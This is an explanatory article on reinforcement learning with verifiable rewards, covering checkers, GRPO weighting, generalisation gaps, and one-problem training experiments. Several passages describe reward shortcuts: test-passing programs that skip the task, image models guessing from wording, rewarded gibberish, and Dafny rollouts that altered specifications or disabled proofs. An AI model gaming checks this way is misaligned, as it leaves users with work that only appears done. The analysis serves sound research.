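# Reinforcement learning from rewards defined by training examples: what a fixed set of answers can and cannot teach

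## How a set of examples becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something and receives a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers first developed the method for games and control problems, where the score comes from the rules of the game or from a simulator. It has recently also become a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, where the score often comes from a file of questions with their answers.

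A set of examples is finite, but the task it represents usually isn't. For example, seven thousand word problems may be used to represent arithmetic, or a few hundred exercises to represent programming. A model can get full marks on the set and still fail at the wider task. It can also get better at problems outside the set, sometimes after training on surprisingly few questions. Whether this improvement happens depends on the questions, how the answers are marked, and what the model could do before training.

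### Policy, rollout, checker

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce an answer, software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer ends. The model therefore assigns a probability, written π(y | x), to every complete output y for any prompt x (the text it responds to). This distribution is called the policy, a term from older work on games and robots. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) defines a policy as the model that maps inputs to actions. For a language model, the input is the prompt and the action is the whole output.

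A rollout is one output sampled from the policy during training. Eight rollouts from the same prompt are usually eight different texts, some ending in the right answer and some not, and training uses that difference.

The marking falls to a program, the checker (papers often say "verifier"). It compares each rollout with the answer key, meaning whatever answers, labels or tests the dataset stores for that prompt, and returns the reward. In the simplest case:

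r(x, y) = 1 if the answer extracted from y matches the stored answer for x, and 0 otherwise.

*CurES* (2025), a paper on choosing training problems efficiently, gives nearly the same formula, except that the reward is 1 when y is "the correct answer for x". *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) writes the reward as a function of the output and a reference answer, and uses rule-based software such as Math-Verify to compare them. The second version is closer to what the computer does. A checker can only apply a rule for comparing the output with a stored string, so its result can be wrong in many ways about whether the answer is correct.

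Even finding the answer in the output takes some care. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for training in which a program assigns the reward. Its checker for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, takes the last number in the rollout and compares it with the stored answer. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the checker looks for the answer in three ways, because models often did not follow the format the prompt asked for. In evaluation, this sometimes raised scores by up to ten points over a single strict format, since the strict check had marked answers wrong when it could not find them.

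The word "verifiable" in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) distinguishes the method from training on human preferences, in which a second model learns what people like and scores the answers. In RLVR, a program does the scoring instead of a learned model, as Verma (2026) explains in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*.

### What an answer key can hold

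The most familiar form of reward checks only the final answer. If the answer key stores "72", a rollout that ends with "72" earns the reward regardless of its reasoning.

Labels work the same way, but with fewer possible answers. Jaeger and Geiger use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and give a reward of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine. They trained an image network to predict the reward for each class, and it reached 95.4% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the same network trained with the usual supervised method. Any labelled dataset can supply rewards this way, though a random guess at the label will sometimes be rewarded.

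Program code needs a different kind of answer key, because two correct programs may have almost no lines in common. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced the model Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued that comparing a program's text with a reference solution cannot account for the huge number of programs that do the same thing. They found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. Their benchmark, HumanEval, instead stores tests, which are pairs of inputs and required outputs. It has 164 problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a program counts as correct if it passes every test for its problem. HumanEval measures models, but tests like these also serve as a reward in training.

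An answer key can also consist of rules. Half of the 29,946 training prompts in *Tulu 3* include constraints on the form of the reply, and each constraint has its own small checking function. Where the dataset holds only examples of success, such as well-written essays, exact comparison is impossible, so another model has to learn the reward from the examples.

### One training step, with numbers

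The most common way of turning these ones and zeros into a change in the model is group relative policy optimization, GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper substitute for an earlier method that trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average over a group of rollouts for the same prompt. (In the original paper a learned model supplied the scores; RLVR puts a checker in its place.)

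Take one prompt and eight rollouts, of which two are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. For rewards of this kind the standard deviation, which measures how much the eight disagree, has a simple form. With k correct out of G,

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G = √(2 × 6) / 8 = 0.433.

Each rollout then gets a weight, called its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The weights sum to zero over the group. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change them. *Tulu 3* gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer, which under GRPO would produce the same weights as a reward of 1.

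For each rollout, the training software then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters (its billions of adjustable numbers) would make that rollout more probable. It multiplies each direction by the rollout's weight, averages over the eight, and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction. This makes the two correct texts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. Real systems average over many prompts at once and limit how far the policy may move, often with a penalty for differing from the starting model.

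Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the resulting step for one prompt equals σ times a difference: the average direction of the correct rollouts minus the average direction of the wrong ones. So the disagreement within the group sets how strongly the prompt pulls on the model. Some values for a group of eight, with the information content that the next part explains:

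| Correct out of 8 | σ | Weight of a correct rollout | Weight of a wrong rollout | Bits per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0 | none | none | 0 |

A lone success gets a large weight, but its group as a whole affects the model less than an evenly split one. If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the prompt because there is nothing to compare. For a model that succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% when p is one half, 10% when it is one quarter, and 92% when it is one in a hundred. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be all successes or all failures on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with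 recorded success rates. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

This arithmetic gives every token of a rollout the same weight, so a mistake in the middle of a correct answer is reinforced along with the rest. Learning also stops on any prompt that the model always gets right, however it reaches the answer. *Rewards as Labels* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the reward only as a label that marks each rollout as correct or wrong. It replaces GRPO's weighting with a classifier's loss function, which trains the model to tell the two groups apart.

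### Copying an answer versus earning a reward

Supervised fine-tuning is the older way to train on a file of examples. The dataset contains complete outputs, written by people or by a stronger model, and training raises the probability of each output, token by token. It minimises the sum of −log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the tokens yₜ of the given output.

*DeepSeekMath* describes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO in one scheme, in which both push the model toward or away from certain outputs but differ in where the outputs come from and how much each one counts. Supervised fine-tuning takes its outputs from the dataset and gives them all a weight of 1. GRPO samples them from the current policy and weights them by relative reward, with negative weights for failures. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to write something it would never have written by itself, while GRPO cannot,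 because it weights only outputs the policy has sampled.

A drawback of supervised fine-tuning is that it trains the model to copy everything in an example. A worked solution contains the idea that solves the problem, but also its writer's phrasing, layout and habits, and nothing in the data separates the idea from the rest. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in terms of information. In reinforcement learning, rollouts are long, but all the information that could improve the model at the task is in their rewards, and a yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit.

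Usually it carries less, because a predictable mark tells the trainer little. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, its reward carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. At p = 0.5 this is exactly one bit, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, show in their case for training on problems that the model solves about half the time. When a quarter of rollouts succeed it is 0.81 bits, so a group of eight yields about six and a half. When one in a hundred succeeds it is 0.08. A written solution can easily carry more: if the model gives each of its tokens a probability of one half, a solution of 200 tokens amounts to 200 bits, though many of them concern style.

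Morris and colleagues tested whether the difference shows up in practice. They froze a Qwen model with seven billion parameters and let training adjust only 13 numbers. The untrained model solved 76% of GSM8K problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%. With 120 trainable numbers, the two methods reached 95% and 84%. Thirteen numbers cannot hold thousands of answers, so the reward did not teach the model a list of answers in this case. Morris and colleagues say that the explanation by information content is still a hypothesis. The supervised runs also had a second disadvantage, because they trained on text that the model had not written.

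### Full marks without the task

How well a policy does on the file and how well it does in general are two different quantities. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, define them as follows. Suppose that the m prompts in the dataset are independent draws from some distribution of prompts P. Then

- training reward = the average, over the m prompts in the dataset, of the expected reward of a rollout;
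- population reward = the expected reward of a rollout on a new prompt drawn from P.

The generalisation gap is the training reward minus the population reward. Researchers can't compute the population reward exactly, so they estimate it on held-out test problems. Sampling also adds noise to the training reward, but more rollouts per prompt can make that noise arbitrarily small. The uncertainty from having only m prompts remains, and it is the basis of Zhu and colleagues' guaranteed lower bounds on population reward.

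Training reward alone can be misleading. In one comparison in *Tulu 3*, a weaker and a stronger starting model reached the same reward on the GSM8K training problems, but starting from the stronger one usually gave a better test score.

The extreme case of overfitting is a policy that only stores the answers. For GSM8K, such a policy would have a table of the 7,473 training problems and their answers. It would print the stored answer for a problem in the table and 0 for any other problem. Its training reward is 1. Its population reward is the chance that a new problem is in the table or has the answer 0, which is close to 0, so the gap is close to 1. The gap is smaller when the answers are class labels, because random guesses are sometimes right. A policy that stores the labels of photographs in ten equally common classes, and guesses at random for other photographs, has a population reward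 of 0.1 and a gap of 0.9. For yes-or-no questions the gap shrinks to 0.5, although the policy has learned no more than before.

A policy that looks up memorized answers in a table earns the same reward on the training prompts as one that does arithmetic. Both answer every training prompt correctly in every rollout, so the rewards within each group are equal and GRPO leaves both policies unchanged. If real training seldom produces such a table, the reason must be what the starting model already does and which solutions are easy to reach from there. A table is hard to reach because the model has to sample each row's answer itself before training can reinforce it, whereas supervised fine-tuning shows the model every answer.

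In *Generalization and Scaling in Reinforcement Learning* (1989), Ackley and Littman compared a small neural network with a table-lookup learner, which kept a separate slot for every input and so could not generalise. Overfitting seemed to them less of an issue than in supervised learning, because learning stops by itself once the learner succeeds consistently. But their learners practised on every possible input, so there were no unseen inputs to test them on.

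### Three kinds of coverage

Whether a finite file teaches the task depends on how much it covers, and "covers" can mean three things.

Prompt coverage is how much of the intended task's variety appears in the training prompts. GSM8K covers grade-school word problems fairly well and geometry hardly at all. The generalisation gap measures only part of this, because it compares performance on the dataset with performance on the distribution the dataset was drawn from. If that distribution is narrower than the task, a policy can have no gap and still be useless on the missing part.

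Check coverage is how many of the wrong outputs for a given prompt the checker can tell from right ones. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting positions from 0. The prompt gives three examples: [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] gives 9, and [30, 13, 24, 321] gives 0. If the answer key held only these three, a program could pass by returning the sum of all numbers at even positions when the first number is odd, and 0 otherwise. On [5, 8, 6, 1], it would return 11, but the right answer is 5. Such a program is a shortcut, an output or strategy that earns the reward without doing the intended task.

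A model can also reach correct final answers through shortcuts. In *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about images. They point out that a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model used the image or guessed from the wording of the question. Adding prompts does not fix this if the same guess works on them. The population reward is then high and the gap is small even though the model does not use the image, because both quantities rely on the same checker.

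Policy coverage is how much probability the starting model already gives to correct outputs, and it determines whether there will be anything to reinforce. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the average number of rollouts needed to see at least one success and one failure on the same prompt as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the success rate. That is about 10 rollouts at a success rate of 10% and about 100 at 1%. At a success rate of zero, no number of rollouts is enough, so the prompt adds nothing to training.

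The usual measure of policy coverage is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred, so for many problems it could write a working program but seldom did. On one problem that Chen and colleagues print, its success rate was 0.005 per sample. At that rate, a hundred samples would contain a solution about 39% of the time, but a GRPO group of eight would contain one only about 4% of the time, so the model would rarely learn from that problem.

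To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues draw n samples per problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. For the group of eight with two correct, pass@4 comes to 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. The tempting alternative, 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, gives 0.68, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

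Comparing pass@k before and after training helps distinguish elicitation, which makes a model do more often what it could already do, from teaching it something new. If pass@1 rises while pass@100 stays the same, the gain is probably elicitation. However, the measure is only as reliable as the checker, and large values of k inflate the scores of policies that guess. On questions with four options, a policy that picks at random has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of 90%.

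## Training on one problem, or on a few problems repeated many times

Prompt coverage is lowest when the training set contains a single problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on one maths problem for up to 2,000 steps. Its scores on other maths problems rose about as much as they did after training on 1,209 problems. With only one problem, a model can earn full marks by memorising one number, so this is where one would most expect training to teach it nothing else.

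The model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters and is from a family that Alibaba built for mathematics. Wang and colleagues copied the chosen problem 128 times to fill a training batch and sampled eight rollouts per copy, so each step of GRPO used 1,024 attempts at the same problem. They tested the model on six benchmarks, including MATH500, which has 500 test problems from MATH.

| Training problems | Number | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
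|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Sail problem | 1 | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Circle problem | 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Sail and circle | 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| Random subset of a larger collection | 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The headline figures of 73.6% and 35.7% come from training on a geometry problem about a circle. Training on the sail problem, which Wang and colleagues analyse most closely, gave scores within a point of both. All the trained scores are somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and used the test problems to choose which version to report, picking the one with the best average on the six benchmarks. They chose the version from the run on 1,209 problems in the same way, so the comparison between large and small sets is still fair.

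### The sail problem

In the problem, wind pressure on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind's speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The task is to find the wind speed that puts 32 pounds of pressure on 4 square feet.

With P = kAV³, the known case gives 4 = k × 2 × 8³, so k = 1/256. Substituting k into the second case gives 32 = (1/256) × 4 × V³, so V³ = 2048 and V is about 12.699. The answer key lists 12.8, although 12.7 is closer.

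The untrained model could already do nearly all of this problem. It usually got as far as the cube root of 2048, but the value it gave for that varied. In 128 samples, 57.8% ended in 12.7 or 12.70, 6.3% in 12.8 and 6.3% in 13. The stored answer was 12.8, so the checker rewarded only about one rollout in sixteen and gave no reward for 12.7, which was more accurate and more common. At that rate, 40% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one success, which is about 50 useful groups in a batch of 128. The error in the stored answer did little harm, since the best MATH500 score was 74.8% with 12.8 and 73.4% when Wang and colleagues changed it to 12.7.

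To choose the problem, Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and recorded how often it solved each one on every pass through the set. They ranked the problems by the variance of that success rate over time. The sail problem came first and the circle problem thirteenth. High variance means the success rate changed a lot during training, so the model probably went through a period of solving the problem only some of the time, which gives GRPO both correct and incorrect answers to compare. Selecting a problem this way requires a training run on the full set, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training on one example saves no computation.

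The ranking mattered less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 14 problems from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. Twelve of the problems raised the best MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points, and the other two raised it by 18 and 9. One of those two had a wrong stored answer and the other was too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward on either. The model still improved in both runs, a first sign that some of the gain did not come from the reward.

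The topic of the training problem also did not determine which topics improved. Training on the circle problem raised accuracy on algebra problems from 37.1% to 89.5%. Training on one number theory problem brought number theory accuracy to 66.1%, while training on a precalculus problem brought it to 82.3%. The circle problem even raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, whereas training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%.

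### Gains after the model had solved its problem

The model's accuracy on the sail and circle problems approached 100% before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. With the sail problem, the average over the six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the circle problem, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalisation. In the run on 1,209 problems, training accuracy had not levelled off after 2,000 steps, but test scores stopped improving noticeably after about 1,000.

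At first sight this should be impossible, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout succeeds. Wang and colleagues explain it by a second term in their training objective, which rewards entropy. The entropy of a next-token distribution measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

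A small bonus for entropy keeps the model trying different wordings and methods, some of which fail. At a success rate of 99%, about 8% of groups of eight contain a failure, which leaves roughly ten useful groups in a batch of 128. A lone failure in a group also carries a large negative weight. Training on the problem therefore keeps testing the model's new habits and discourages those that break a solution it already had. Wang and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. In support, they found that the reward's contribution to the updates stayed above zero after step 100, and that the model improved little beyond step 150 without the entropy bonus. The bonus added 2.3 points to the average, and sampling rollouts with more randomness added another 0.8.

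They also considered grokking, in which a small network memorises its training data and only much later starts to generalise. Grokking depends heavily on weight decay, which pulls the network's parameters toward zero. Here weight decay made no real difference. MATH500 accuracy was 71.8% with the reward term alone and 71.4% with weight decay added.

An experiment in *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that a model needs to see failures on a problem it already solves before it can learn more from it. The experiment used 4,300 MATH problems that a model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. Two passes of ordinary GRPO on these problems raised the average over eight benchmarks from 28.2% to 28.9% for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 35.8% to 38.7% for Qwen3-4B. When Yang and colleagues had the model write wrong solutions on purpose and put two of them into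 each group of eight, the averages reached 31.5% and 41.2%. When they instead added imaginary zeros to the rewards, so that every correct rollout got a positive weight but the model saw no actual failures, the smaller model improved by less and the larger one ended up below ordinary GRPO. This suggests that the content of the failed attempts matters as well as the weights.

Wang and colleagues eventually saw overfitting, after about 1,400 steps on the sail problem and 1,800 on the circle problem. By then the model had made more than a million attempts at the same question. At step 1,860 its output on the sail problem was a long string of unrelated words in several languages and fragments of code, with the correct calculation mixed in. On test problems, the same version of the model still wrote readable solutions and scored 74.0% on MATH500. On one cubic equation it tried a method it had not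 used at step 1,300.

The gibberish is easy to explain. The checker looks only at the final answer, so a correct calculation surrounded by nonsense gets the same reward as a clean solution, and the entropy bonus favours the nonsense. It is surprising that the damage was limited to the training prompt for so long. This overfitting would also be hard to notice from the usual metrics, since training reward was near its maximum and test accuracy was close to its best.

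### How much of the gain was formatting

The benchmarks require the model to put its final answer in a marked box. The untrained model did so on only about 60% of MATH500 problems. Up to about 40% of its responses also ended in repetition, which could prevent it from giving a final answer. Training on one problem is enough to correct both faults, and correcting them helps on every topic. Wang and colleagues ran several controls, reported in their appendices, to find out how much of the gain from training on one problem comes from these corrections.

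| What Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B received | MATH500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Four standard worked examples in the prompt, no training | 49.8% | 18.0% |
| The sail problem and a solution in the prompt, no training | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| 20 steps of the entropy bonus, no reward | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Reward for any answer the checker could find, sail problem | 65.4% | 29.2% |
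| Reward for the correct answer, cube root of 2048 only | 65.4% | 30.0% |
| Reward for the correct answer, sail problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |

The most informative control rewarded the model for giving an answer that the checker could find, whether or not it was correct. This format reward produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained on MATH500, or 80%, and 11.6 of the 17.4 points gained on the average, or two thirds. Format accounted for a similar share of the gain from training on 1,209 problems. With the format reward alone, that run reached 65.0% on MATH500, almost the same as the run on the sail problem. Much of the surprise in the one-example result therefore comes from the low starting score, which either dataset could double without teaching much mathematics.

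"Formatting" is a slightly misleading word for this, however, because more of the model's solutions reached the correct answer after training. Wang and colleagues used a larger model, QwQ-32B, to check whether each MATH500 response contained the correct answer anywhere, inside a box or not. It found correct answers in 35.8% of the untrained model's responses and 74.6% of the responses at step 1,860. The ordinary checker's scores were almost the same, at 36.0% and 74.0%, so it had not been missing correct answers from the untrained model. A reward for reaching any answer probably helped because it taught the model to finish its solutions.

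Between the start and step 60, the share of boxed answers rose from 60% to 97%, and MATH500 accuracy rose from 36.0% to 69.8%. After that, accuracy rose another four points while the share of boxed answers stayed the same or fell slightly, so better formatting cannot explain the later gain.

In the entropy control, training only pushed the model to be less certain of each next token. It gave the model no information about which answers were right or which ones the checker could read. After 20 steps, the model's MATH500 score had still risen by 27.4 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that this gain also came from corrected formatting, because the scores resemble those from the format reward. A little extra randomness could plausibly break the loops in which the model repeats itself, but they did not test this. Nothing kept the model's text sensible, so as training continued its output became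 random and its test accuracy fell to zero.

This control explains the results on the two problems for which the model almost never earned a reward, because the entropy bonus was still active in those runs. It also explains why the best MATH500 score was still 64.4% when Wang and colleagues changed the stored answer for the sail problem to a seven-digit number that the model never guessed. When the stored answer was 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, the best score was only 57.0%. Any benefit the reward adds beyond formatting depends on reinforcing mostly sound solutions.

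### What the single example taught

Most of the gain from training on the sail problem was elicitation, which relied on good policy coverage. The training did not teach the model mathematical facts. The untrained model could already set up and solve the sail equation, and knowing how to take a cube root is little help with probability or geometry. The clearest evidence comes from putting the sail problem in the prompt, together with a solution the model itself had written, and changing no parameters. This raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH500, most of the improvement that came from training on the problem, which brought it to 79.2%.

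The problem's content still mattered. When Wang and colleagues cut the problem down to its last step, finding the cube root of 2048, the average reached 30.0%, hardly more than with the format reward. The full problem requires several steps in order, so there is more reasoning for the reward to reinforce. They think the extra steps also give the model more room to explore once it has learned the answer. Late in training, after about 1,250 steps, "recheck" and similar signs of the model reviewing its work became more common in its test solutions, though the untrained model had sometimes written this way too.

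In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each. The reward came from the model's own confidence rather than an answer key, and the rollout with the highest reward was usually wrong. Even so, the model began to correctly answer two unseen problems it had been getting wrong. Training had made it favour its most confident answers, which helped on problems where those answers were correct. The test included only two unseen problems, but it shows that training on one problem can improve the answer to another without supplying any correct information.

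Contamination may have contributed to the MATH500 figures, since the benchmark's problems have been public for years. It cannot fully explain them, because scores also rose on competition problems from 2025.

### Other models and other tasks

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on other models, with the sail problem as the single example. These are averages over the same six benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | 1 problem | 16 chosen problems | 1,209 problems |
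|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | not given | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | not given | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | not given | 19.8% |

Training on one problem nearly matched training on 1,209 only where the larger set also added little beyond the first improvement. The larger set was clearly better for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B and for the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to write long solutions. The DeepSeek model's performance began to fall after about 100 steps on the single problem, but it improved for longer when trained on 4 or 16 problems. For both models, training on 16 problems closed most of the gap between one problem and 1,209.

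Meta's Llama gained little from either dataset, and in nearly every setting it began to get worse before step 200. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained the same Llama model on a full set of maths prompts, and its MATH500 score rose only from 43.6% to 46.8%, which suggests that the model matters more here than the number of problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on training sets of between 8 and 2,048 problems and attributed the difference between them to earlier training on mathematics. After the researchers trained a Llama model further on mathematical text, it responded to reinforcement learning much more like Qwen.

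Training on one problem also helps a stronger starting model less. *ReSI-Math* (2026) began with a model that already solved 85.8% of MATH500. Training on one problem picked at random from 28 candidates raised the model's overall average from 53.23% to 53.31%, while its MATH500 score fell slightly. Training on a problem selected to suit the model's current ability raised the average to 54.16%. Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of problem made a difference, but the gain here was less than one point, far from a doubling.

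Outside mathematics, the improvement can be limited to problems similar to the training example. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on single logic puzzles. Neither model ever solved the first puzzle chosen, so the researchers used two others, which Qwen had solved in 5 and 1 of 16 attempts. The models soon learned these puzzles and got better at new puzzles of the same type, but not at other types. In mathematics, a problem about a sail and one about divisors both require a long calculation that ends in a boxed number, so training on one can improve performance on the other. Different types of logic puzzle may have less in common. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) achieved broader improvement by training on one synthetic problem that drew on several disciplines. This gave the strongest results in a comparison that included training on sets of over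 a thousand natural problems.

### The same number of steps with fewer problems

Experiments with a single problem are an extreme case, and they mix two questions: how many different problems a model needs, and how long it should train. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, separated them by holding the length of training fixed. If D is the number of different problems and τ (tau) is the number of times the model meets each one, then

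D × τ = a constant.

With a budget of 50,000 presentations, for example, τ = 1 would mean 50,000 different problems, τ = 25 would mean 2,000, and τ = 100 would mean 500. Every run makes the same number of updates, so any difference in the result comes from repetition.

Tan and colleagues trained models from the Qwen2.5 family with GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0. For each run they drew a new random subset from the full collection, keeping the same mix of difficulty. They sorted each subset from easy to hard and repeated that order on every pass. Otherwise, a run with more repetition might also have seen easier problems or a different order. They measured the share of wrong answers on 500 held-out problems from the same collection.

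Repeating each problem up to 25 times caused no significant loss compared with using each problem once, but 100 repetitions caused clear overfitting. For this collection and these models, the limit therefore lies somewhere between 25 and 100 repetitions. A team with 2,000 good problems could get about the same result as one with 50,000, as long as both train for the same number of steps.

*Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) found a similar pattern when it varied the size of the training set. All sizes reached comparable accuracy on two maths benchmarks except the smallest, which had eight problems. This agrees with Tan and colleagues but fits less well with Wang and colleagues' success with a single problem. How the problems were selected may partly explain the difference. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 16 problems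 Wang and colleagues chose averaged 42.5%, while 16 random ones averaged 40.2%, no better than the sail problem alone.

The two experiments tested different things, which may explain why Tan and colleagues saw harm at 100 repetitions while Wang and colleagues saw gains from presenting one problem 128 times in every step. Wang and colleagues started from a model that often failed to finish its answers, added an entropy bonus, and chose the best version of the model from during training. Almost any problem would have produced most of their gain. Tan and colleagues compared runs at the end of a fixed budget, on new problems from the same collection as the training set, where a model that had seen more kinds of problem would have an advantage.

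### Why repetition does so little harm

In reinforcement learning, each pass over a problem uses the same prompt but generates new rollouts. Training on one problem 25 times, with eight rollouts each time, yields 200 different solutions from a policy that changes between passes. The usual worry about repetition comes from supervised fine-tuning, where each pass shows the model the same text.

The pressure to memorise also weakens as the model improves. The share of groups of eight attempts with both successes and failures falls from 99% at a success rate of 50% to 57% at 90% and under 1% at 99.9%, so a problem that the model has mastered gradually drops out of training. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this effect because it gives every example the same weight.

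These reasons are sound, but they can't be the full explanation, because supervised fine-tuning sometimes benefits from repetition too. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) also kept the number of updates fixed, and trained Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions. Training on 400 solutions 128 times gave scores 12 to 26 points higher on three benchmarks than training on 51,200 solutions once. The gains stopped when the model had memorised its training data well enough to predict nearly every token.

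Part of their explanation is that repetition taught the models to finish their answers. Models that had seen each solution once finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit, while models trained for 32 passes finished about 89%. So in both kinds of training, a small set can be enough when the model mainly needs to learn a habit that all the examples share. There is less reason to expect this when each problem calls for something different, or when the starting model knows little about the task.

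### A run that overfitted

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives an example of training on a few problems repeated many times. The task was to write programs in Dafny, a programming language whose software can prove that a program meets a written specification. Dafny is not widely used, and the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, earned an average reward of 0.022 on the validation problems before training.

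The dataset had 618 training prompts and 265 validation prompts, and Tan sampled eight rollouts per training prompt. A program earned 1 if Dafny could prove it correct, 0.1 if it compiled but Dafny could not prove it correct, and 0 otherwise. Programs that altered the specification or switched off the proof also earned 0.

| Point in training | Passes through the data | Training reward | Validation reward |
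|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | not given | 0.022 |
| Step 430 | 11.3 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500 | 13.2 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

At step 430 the training and validation rewards were almost equal. By step 500 the training reward was much higher, the validation reward was lower, and the estimated generalisation gap had grown from about 0.01 to 0.21. Tan reads this as overfitting. The gap widened after about 13 passes through the data, whereas Tan and colleagues found 25 passes harmless in mathematics.

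The final drop in validation reward is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. A fall of 0.042 on 265 prompts is about 11 more failures, and with one sample per prompt, each validation score has a standard error of about 0.03. Training reward is also noisy, because each step uses only 16 prompts. Tan's observation that validation reward was lower than training reward on average over the run is more persuasive. Many of the specifications were also loose enough for a trivial program to satisfy, so even the validation reward overstated how well the model could program.

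A second run shows why a falling validation score is not enough to diagnose overfitting. Tan removed the loosest specifications, expanded the collection to 919 training tasks, and started again. Validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 by step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090. A model that is memorising its training problems should do better on them, so the fact that both rewards fell points to unstable training.

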